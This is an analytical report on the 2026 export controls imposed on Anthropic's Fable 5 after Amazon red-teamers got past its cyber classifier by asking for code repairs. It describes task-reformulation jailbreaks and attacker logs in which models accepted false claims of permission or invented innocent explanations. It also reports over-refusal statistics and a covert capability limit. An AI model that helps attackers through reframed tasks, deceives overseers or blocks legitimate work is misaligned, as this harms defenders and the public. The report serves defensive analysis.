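The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under US export-control rules, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

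On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

### What is public about the finding

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. Most of the public information about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

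By her account, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. As with the 1,024-function program, the corrected copy shows where the flaws were.

Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), was narrower. Issued on the night of the order, it describes "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and doesn't mention planted ones. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

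Programmers call such a demonstration a proof of concept, and security teams often use one to understand a flaw before fixing it. Amazon's concerns centred on this ability, according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). This ability is closer than repair to what Fable 5 was supposed to withhold, since Anthropic's own rules put exploit development in the high-risk tier. People will probably judge the case differently depending on whether they see it as a request to fix bugs or a request that ended in an exploit, and outsiders can't check which description fits better without the report.

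### The government's concern

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a copy of his letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also made the stronger claim that the bypass, found by Amazon and five other companies, opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

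Nothing public supports that claim. Moussouris and Anthropic both describe something much smaller, though the other five companies' findings aren't public and could be more serious. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision. Their *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) also asks whether other available models had the same capability.

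A more modest version of the government's concern is harder to dismiss. If a plain change of task gets past the safeguard on a minor flaw, it might also do so on a serious one. On this view, what the researchers extracted matters less than what the safeguard was blocking. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if users could easily jailbreak Fable 5's safeguards, the model could pose foreseeable risks of a size that prompts government intervention in other technologies.

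Anthropic replied that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that nearly all new releases would halt if the government recalled every developer's models over narrow jailbreaks. That is a good objection to a rule against any bypass, since the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tried. It is a weaker objection to a rule that covers only low-effort bypasses of models at Mythos's level.

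However, the bypass can't fully explain the order, because the controls also covered Mythos 5. Vetted users of that model already had its cyber safeguards lifted, so they didn't need a bypass. Herrera and Nolan report that officials were already unhappy about the number of organisations, many of them overseas, that Anthropic was giving access to Mythos, and that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government's decision is therefore poor evidence of how serious Amazon's finding was.

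### Moussouris's argument that this was ordinary defence

Moussouris argued that the request was defensive and that answering it wasn't a bypass. People who maintain software need a model that will fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fixes matter and help confirm that they work. She called this the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security. In her view, developers couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defensive security.

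She is right that the request is ordinary, but we can't tell from that who is sending it. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws. The test used open-source programs, which anyone can download, so a user who asks for a repair may have no connection with the people who maintain the code.

Her claim that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" was partly right. Anthropic blocked it within three weeks, but the new classifier also stopped more harmless work, as she had predicted. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so how much defenders lose depends on how much better Fable 5 is. A maintainer may barely notice the switch when fixing a simple bug, but may not get a fix for a difficult one.

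The critics' case has some internal tension. Moussouris and about 100 other security professionals had signed an open letter by June 15, and the number later approached 150. According to Kahn, the letter said that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding flaws and weaponising exploits, but also that the order took the best capabilities away from defenders. Defenders can easily switch to other models if those are just as good. But if defenders lose a lot by switching, attackers who get past the safeguard must gain something too.

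The letter can still be right if the advantage is modest and helps defenders more than attackers. A defender wants to find every flaw in a program, while an attacker may need only one, so a somewhat more thorough model could help the defender more. Nobody in the dispute measured whether it does. Moussouris acknowledged that most of the signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what other models can generally do than of what happened in the tests.

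### How the safety margin works

Anthropic argued in its defence that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. The margin is there because classifiers make errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each request has a true level of danger from 0 to 100 and that a developer wants to block requests at 70 or above. The classifier estimates this level with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it blocks every request it scores at 70 or more, it will miss half of those whose true level is exactly 70. Lowering the threshold to 50 reduces that share to about 2%.

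The band from 50 to 70 is the safety margin. The classifier blocks most requests in this band, even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get an answer.

A margin also protects against some jailbreaks. Suppose a change of wording makes every request look 15 points safer, and the classifier makes no other errors. A request at 60 now scores 45 and gets through, which Anthropic would call a minor jailbreak. A request at 70 scores 55, so the classifier still blocks it. Without the margin, the same change would let through every request below 85.

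Anthropic said every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor in this sense. This fits its later description of its rules, which class finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk work. Anthropic expects the classifiers to allow many such requests, but they still block a large fraction as part of the margin.

Finding flaws that other models can't easily find is high-risk under the same rules. Two users could therefore send the same request with different files, one containing a beginner's mistake and the other a flaw that only a few experts could recognise. The first request would be in the safety margin, while the second would be well outside it. In my numerical example, the true level of danger would be 60 for the first and perhaps 80 for the second.

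To tell them apart, the classifier has to judge from the file or the model's answer how hard the flaw is, and a small classifier may be unable to do that. The margin helps only if the classifier already gives the dangerous repair a higher score. If both look like routine maintenance, the classifier lets both through when the task changes.

### What the weaker models' success shows

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

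If this is correct, the capability gain in those cases (what the bypass gave an attacker beyond the tools already available) was close to zero. A blocked user could have found the same flaws with Opus 4.8, so the restriction withheld very little on this code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the code. Anthropic also didn't report how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms came with the correct answers. Still, the result is believable. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. He told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

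The comparison is weak evidence about harder flaws. Suppose Fable 5 and a weaker model both find 95% of easy flaws, while Fable 5 finds 60% of hard ones and the weaker model finds 10%. An attacker who already had the weaker model would gain no advantage on easy flaws from a bypass that worked on everything, but would gain a 50-percentage-point advantage on hard ones. A test that used only easy flaws would show no advantage, whether or not the bypass worked on hard ones.

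These percentages are invented, but the gap on hard flaws seems to be real. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes the model as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" in cybersecurity. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one release, whereas earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs. The two efforts may have differed in length and method, so the ratio doesn't measure the models' relative skill, but a twelvefold difference is hard to attribute entirely to those factors.

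The design of Amazon's test may also have favoured easy flaws. Researchers need to know where the flaws are to check a model's answers, and the simplest way is to use known flaws or plant new ones. Known flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, and planted ones may be easier to spot than flaws that experienced programmers have overlooked for years. The report's examples therefore don't show that the technique was limited to easy flaws.

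Anthropic stated that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That could be true of the technique in general, since the classifiers might have stopped the model if its answer had included a more serious flaw. But Anthropic's published account doesn't describe a test on flaws that weaker models couldn't find. Such a test would have addressed the government's concern much more directly than the comparison did.

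### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but worked with the government to train a classifier to block it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few cases where the model does provide information, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much. Anthropic itself classifies debugging and fixing simple flaws as benign, so many of these extra blocks are mistakes.

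The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Because the old safeguards had failed to block the technique, this judgement describes overall strength and is little evidence about this bypass.

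Amazon was also satisfied. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote that its red team had helped improve Fable 5's protections. She said the most important aim was to prevent adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". That suggests Amazon, like the government, cared more about difficult flaws than about those in its report. Lutnick withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It is unclear from his wording whether the classifier or something else had reduced the risk.

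Moussouris was less pleased, arguing in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that sending this work to Opus 4.8 leaves the organisations that most need help more exposed. Most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers had kept working with GPT-5.5 and other capable models throughout. She also remarked that if a block depends on what is in a file, whether the model refuses can leak information about the file.

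Her argument about attackers is strongest for easy flaws, which the other models can find too. For the hardest flaws, attackers may have no equally good substitute, at least until competing models catch up. She expected many to match Fable and Mythos within months. If they do, the restriction would hinder attackers less but defenders just as much.

### What 99% on one technique can show

Anthropic's figure is for one technique, and the company hasn't said how many attempts it covers, what code it used or how far it varied the wording. Zhou and colleagues found that different requests failed in different wordings, which suggests that varying the wording could matter a lot. If just under 1% of attempts get through, someone who submits a program of 1,000 files one at a time could still get nearly ten answers, although these may be the vague ones Anthropic describes.

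Whether the classifier would stop other reformulations depends on what it learned. If it learned to recognise requests that resemble those in Amazon's report, a different kind of task could still get the same information. If it learned to recognise answers that reveal a serious flaw, the kind of task should matter much less. Either would produce a figure above 99% on the reported technique.

The extra false positives don't show whether the classifier had learned only the form of the request or was detecting revealed flaws. Either kind of classifier would flag a lot of routine work, because programmers ask for repairs all the time and good repairs reveal flaws.

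Experience elsewhere gives some reason for doubt. Unlearning often failed to carry over to new questions about the same facts, and the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI's fixes. A fairer test of Fable 5's classifier would leave some kinds of task out of its training and then measure how often it blocked them, using both easy and hard flaws. It would also need to measure how much harmless work of each kind the classifier blocked, because a classifier that blocked everything would otherwise score 100%.

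The question matters less for source code now that Fable 5.1 lets users search it for vulnerabilities directly. With that release, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It still matters for compiled programs, where a safeguard that recognised only one way of asking would miss the others.

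## Records of real use: misuse and blocked legitimate work

Amazon's researchers found their bypass while testing a safeguard. Most of what we know about real attackers comes from logs that coding tools leave on users' computers and from developers' records of their own traffic.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Tools such as Claude Code keep logs of what the user types. Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered logs like these from machines that attackers had used. Its report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, came out in August 2026 and contains ten case studies. The researchers call their collection significant but don't give its size, so the cases can't show how often anything happens.

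They found that attackers used almost no technical tricks. Most of the time, attackers told the model they had permission, and it complied. One Chinese-speaking user described the work as a hacking competition, although the targets included live surveillance cameras. The model carried out more than 4,200 actions for this user in two long sessions. Other attackers divided an operation into small jobs so that no single request looked like an attack.

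In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail system asked the model whether the project was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the emails. When the operator replied that the recipients were former users, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for database names that suggested otherwise.

Models did sometimes refuse. One refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations with the same user it accepted a brief claim of ownership and then attacked passwords. Another refused to look for flaws in an app for a Spanish-speaking attacker, who switched to an uncensored model and eventually obtained a database of over 1,300 users.

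Talos concluded that the safeguards hadn't provided much protection. That is fair for these cases, but attackers who gave up after one refusal wouldn't be among them, because they would have left only a short log and no attack to report.

### A campaign in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

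The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually exposed the group, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

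Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Google Cloud also describes invented expert roles in its account of how attackers used its Gemini models, so false claims about the user aren't limited to one company's products.

### Whether attackers change the task

Neither Talos nor Anthropic describes anyone who was refused restricted information and then got it through a repair, completion or comparison task. The many repair requests in Talos's logs are ordinary debugging. For example, the bulk mailer repeatedly had the model fix broken dashboards and failed deliveries, and the model's earlier changes had caused many of the faults.

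In one of Talos's cases, a model resisted repairing a tool more than it had resisted building it. An attacker who claimed to be testing a home network asked for a tool to flood targets with traffic, and the model built it after some questions. It began to object only when the attacker later asked for changes and fixes, probably because of the number of devices connecting. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By the time of these later requests, the conversation contained much better evidence of the tool's purpose than the first request had.

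In the case closest to a completion task, an attacker used AI to expand public demonstration code for a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files and the finished tools but no conversation with the model, so we can't tell whether it had first refused a more direct request.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a repair task with an openly harmful purpose. A Russian espionage group had AI agents modify its malware each time a security product detected it, until it was no longer detected. A rule against helping with malware would cover this without a separate rule for repairs.

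The same account includes a user who rephrased a request after Claude objected, though the subject was propaganda. The user worked for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic and had Claude score staff members' articles partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the user relabelled it in neutral terms but kept the scoring the same.

The lack of a clear case is weak evidence that attackers don't use task reformulation, because a successful attempt would look like ordinary work. If someone submitted the program with 1,024 functions and got back a corrected copy, the exchange would appear in the log as routine maintenance. Even when users openly asked for attacks, Talos found it hard to tell whether they were working for a client. One user whom Talos judged legitimate used a model to help produce more than 40 findings for a real bug bounty, and an attacker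 could have made many of the same requests.

The records also overrepresent attackers who were careless or unusually active. Talos could only study people who had left logs behind. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through sustained activity, which a few repair requests wouldn't produce. It chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse".

Still, attackers who can get help by claiming permission have little reason to try subtler methods such as task reformulation. Reformulation may become more common if developers stop models from accepting such claims, so its apparent absence from these records is weak evidence of how attackers will behave later.

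### Open models and resold access

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September 2026. The attackers used red-teaming software together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". According to the agency, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

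Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's classifiers. For the attacks the agency describes, a refusal by Fable 5 would therefore probably lead the attacker to switch models but not prevent the attack. The Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos's logs switched models in this way.

Restricting a model is more useful when it is far ahead of the unrestricted alternatives. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. As in the Fable 5 dispute, restricting a leading model matters mainly for the vulnerabilities that are hardest to find and exploit.

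Someone who buys a stolen API key (a code that lets software use a customer's account) can evade measures that depend on the account, such as bans and identity checks, but their requests still go through the developer's servers, where the classifiers check them. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and blended the requests with the owners' normal traffic. A developer that relies on an account's history to tell maintainers from attackers may therefore mistake an attacker using a maintainer's stolen key for the maintainer.

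Some attackers apparently still think the strongest models are worth pursuing. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, none of which worked.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos during the nine months covered by its 2026 account. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months. Attackers also accomplished a lot with weaker Claude models, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

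### How often Fable 5 blocked ordinary work

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers blocked requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests, so it isn't a false positive rate. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were spread at random, blocks in 5% of sessions would mean that the classifiers blocked about 0.26% of requests.

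However, the blocks were concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic had set the model to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have met the restriction constantly, while a novelist might never have seen it. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

Some of the blocks were plainly wrong. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of almost every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". He said the model hadn't read any files or used any tools before the switch. Since this happened in nearly every session, the greeting probably wasn't the cause, but the report doesn't establish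 what was.

The safeguards also prevented independent evaluators from fully testing Fable 5:

- Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. It published scores that combined the two models' answers.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It sometimes switched models in the middle of a task.
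- ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. Anthropic keeps this data partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, so the obstacle here was monitoring rather than a classifier.

An overall score can hide how much a restriction hinders users in one field. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's score on the Vals AI general index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell by more than a third.

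Complaints are a poor measure of how many people a safeguard affects, because users have to notice a block before they can report it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the original Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction, which deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. People learned of the restriction from the system card, and Anthropic apologised and said it would make it visible.

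Users can miss even a visible restriction. Claude Code, for example, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. A programmer who reads logs and files bug reports is much more likely to complain than a nurse who gets a slightly weaker answer. Researchers who stop asking about biology won't appear in the figures for blocked requests. People also sometimes complain about blocks the developer intended, so not every complaint is evidence of a false positive.

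Complaints can also mislead readers about when a problem began. *Fable's return and fallout* describes users who said that Fable 5 had got worse after its return in July, blocking basic biology questions and restricting coding more. The coding complaint fits the classifier that Anthropic had added after Amazon's report. But the biology restriction dated from the launch, so some users may have noticed it only after the model returned.

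### How an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

If harmful requests are rare enough, even an accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
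| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 blocks, about 9%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the classifier would have to cut the share of harmless requests it blocks from 1% to about 0.1% while still catching as many harmful ones. Making the classifier stricter could catch at most 10 more harmful requests. If this doubled the rate of wrong blocks to 2%, it would also stop another 9,990 harmless requests.

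A developer could easily overlook task reformulation in its traffic. Starting from the same numbers, suppose attackers begin presenting their requests as repairs, and the classifier now catches only half of them. It makes 500 correct blocks instead of 990, so total blocks fall from 10,980 to 10,490, or about 4.5%. An ordinary change in what users ask about could produce a drop of that size, even though the number of harmful requests getting through has risen from 10 to 500. To detect the problem, the developer would have to examine a sample of allowed requests or test the classifier with its own harmful requests presented as repairs.

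### The August 2026 change to the biology safeguards

Anthropic had restricted biology so broadly because Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. It knew the restriction would frustrate legitimate users.

On August 7 Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users understand symptoms, interpret lab results and learn biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it would serve those users through vetted access.

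The size of the reduction suggests how imprecise the original restriction was. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks involved requests the company now considers acceptable. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally react to harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't publish how many such requests each version missed.

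The old classifier may have been harder to evade by changing the task. It blocked nearly everything about biology, so a user gained little by asking for a correction instead of an answer, since the corrected text was still about biology. The new classifier has to distinguish a student's question from a researcher's, so how a user presents a request could matter more.

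## Judging requests by content, user and consequence

Anthropic's new biology classifier still judges requests partly by subject. A developer that wants to rely less on subject can consider what an answer would contribute to an attack, who is asking, and what else that user has asked. If someone still finds a bypass, the developer and the government have to decide how serious it is.

### Rating the content of a request

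Linder and colleagues designed their framework for cybersecurity refusals partly because models react too much to how a request sounds. Three leading models agreed to search cloud storage for passwords and then erase the access logs, but all three refused when the same request came with an openly malicious introduction.

The framework rates the technical work on five dimensions, regardless of its stated purpose. The table applies them to one of the paper's harmless examples. A user asks the model to review the settings of a domain name system (DNS), which directs web traffic and email to the right machines. The model should suggest protections against forgery unless they would slow the system down too much.

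| Dimension | What it measures | Rating for the DNS review |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer shows | Practitioner (about 3 to 10 years' experience) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Significant |
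| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users send such requests | Quite uncommon |

A developer then needs a policy that turns the ratings into a decision. The strictest of three example policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It blocks the DNS review because the risk is medium, even though the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The two looser policies use all five ratings and allow the review. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest policy would block many legitimate requests.

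Since the framework ignores stated purposes, a cover story shouldn't affect the ratings. A change of task can affect them, even if an attacker would learn the same thing. For example, a user can ask where the flaw is in the 1,024-function program or ask for a corrected copy. Either answer reveals the location, so the ratings for contribution, risk and complexity should be similar. But the rating for defensive benefit depends on whether the model only detects a weakness or also removes it, and legitimate users often ask for repairs. The paper rates a request to scan a company's code for common flaws and propose fixes as "quite common". A policy could therefore block the question but allow the repair, which would still give an attacker the location. That may be the right decision if the repair helps defenders enough.

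A repair is also hard to rate in advance, because technical complexity depends on the expertise in the answer, and nobody knows how much expertise a repair will take until the flaw has been found.

Linder and colleagues didn't test the framework on requests reformulated as other tasks, and they leave jailbreaks to future work. Security experts rated example requests by hand. They looked for pairs with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently, and refined the dimensions until they found no obvious pairs of this kind.

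One comparison uses two requests for instructions on making software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques classify the two identically, but the framework rates the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common. This is evidence that the framework can distinguish between similar requests. To withstand task reformulation, it would also have to identify when requests that look different would reveal the same information.

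A developer would also need a classifier to assign the ratings automatically. The experts mostly agreed on offensive contribution, but the researchers call the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommend basing them on collected data.

They also suggest that a model could give a partial answer instead of refusing. This works better for questions than for repairs, because a partial explanation can leave out the dangerous details, but a partial repair might leave a security hole open without the owner realising.

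### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cyber use, based on what attackers and defenders could gain from each. The table shows which categories include work related to repair and comparison.

| Category | What the classifiers should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Allow | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, installing patches, translating code into a more secure language |
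| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find |
| High-risk dual use | Block | Finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, developing exploits |
| Prohibited | Block | Debugging, modifying or improving malware |

These are Anthropic's intentions for Fable 5 rather than test results, and with Fable 5.1 it relaxed the restriction on searching source code.

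Explaining what a security patch changed isn't on any of the published lists. Managing patches and asking about historical vulnerabilities are both benign, which suggests that an explanation would usually be allowed. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so in a comparison task the restriction seems to apply when the user asks for an exploit, and the model may already have explained the flaw by then. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to turn the explanation into a working exploit.

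Repair is harder to classify because a maintainer's request to fix any bugs can be benign or high-risk depending on how hard the flaw is to find, as the dispute over Fable 5 illustrated. An input classifier has to classify the request before anyone has found the flaw. An exchange classifier can use the answer, but it has to detect that other models couldn't have made the correction. If it blocks the answer, the maintainer still has a serious flaw and may not know it.

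The category can also change while the program stays the same. Finding the flaw moves from high-risk to low-risk work as competing models improve, and fixing it is benign once someone has publicly identified it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A developer therefore has to keep testing what other models can do, or its classifiers will keep blocking work that no longer gives attackers an advantage.

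Anthropic says it allows ordinary vulnerability finding because defenders gain more than attackers from responsible public disclosure. This argument is good when the person who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, but weaker when an anonymous user downloads someone else's program, asks for a corrected copy and tells nobody.

### Who is asking

A developer that knew who was asking could give the maintainer the repair and withhold it from the anonymous user. Linder and colleagues suggest levels of access, from basic registration to full identity checks, with fewer restrictions for better-verified users. Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos and OpenAI's identity checks for security professionals already work similarly.

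Vetted users have little need to reformulate a task, but reformulation works as well as before for everyone else. Vetting might let a developer be stricter with unverified users, since professionals have another way to get help, but only if the people who need that help can qualify.

Moussouris expected that most organisations that need help with security would never qualify for Mythos. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program alone may not have an organisation for Anthropic to vet. OpenAI's identity check is easier for such a person to pass, but it establishes less. A verified security professional can still upload somebody else's program, and their name and job title don't show whether the owner agreed.

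Exemptions can also go wrong inside the developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant only for internal use that disabled blocking and logging for contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone with harmful aims could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

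The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the 62, but an attacker hired as a red-teamer would have produced transcripts that looked like red-teaming, and staff read only about 8% of those.

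Criminals can also steal an account that has passed every check. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes attackers using compromised accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining multiple requests together. If the stolen account belonged to a vetted organisation, the thief would get its looser safeguards. A developer that relaxes restrictions for trusted users therefore has more reason to monitor those users' accounts.

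### Patterns across many requests

A single repair request reveals little about who sent it, but a series can reveal more. Suppose there are 1,000 legitimate accounts for every attacker's account, and that an attacker is twice as likely as a legitimate user to submit another unrelated program for repair. If each submission counts as independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds that the account is an attacker's by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising them from 1:1,000 to about 1:1. This evidence depends on whose programs the user submits, so it remains even if the user asks for a repair instead of the flaw's location.

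Spreading the requests over several accounts would weaken the evidence. If the attacker sent two programs from each of five accounts, the odds for any one account would be only 4 in 1,000. The developer would have to recognise that the five accounts belong together to recover the evidence. Someone who needs just one repair leaves no pattern. A consultant who fixes software for many clients could look exactly like an attacker, which is a good reason to combine monitoring with vetting.

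Monitoring of this kind requires records. Under a rule in force since June 9, 2026, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for 30 days on Mythos-class models, which include every version of Fable 5 (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). The rule changed the terms for organisations that had used Claude with no retention. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the records. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic keeps the records partly to detect attackers who try hundreds of slight variations of a request, as well as spying and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

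Regulated businesses objected to the data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would breach privacy rules, including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation.

Anthropic responded with a system that lets a customer hold the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. They send any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. OpenAI has previewed a system with a similar aim. It would detect misuse spread over many requests without OpenAI reading them.

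Anthropic's system entered public beta on November 24, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic thus temporarily gave up the records on those customers that it considered necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

Warning the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key, but works less well if the people reading the warnings are involved in the misuse. Keeping each customer's records separate may also make it harder to connect requests that an attacker sends through several customers' accounts.

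A monitor also has to judge each conversation well enough to know which ones to connect. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses a conversation immediately after answering. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The assessment adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

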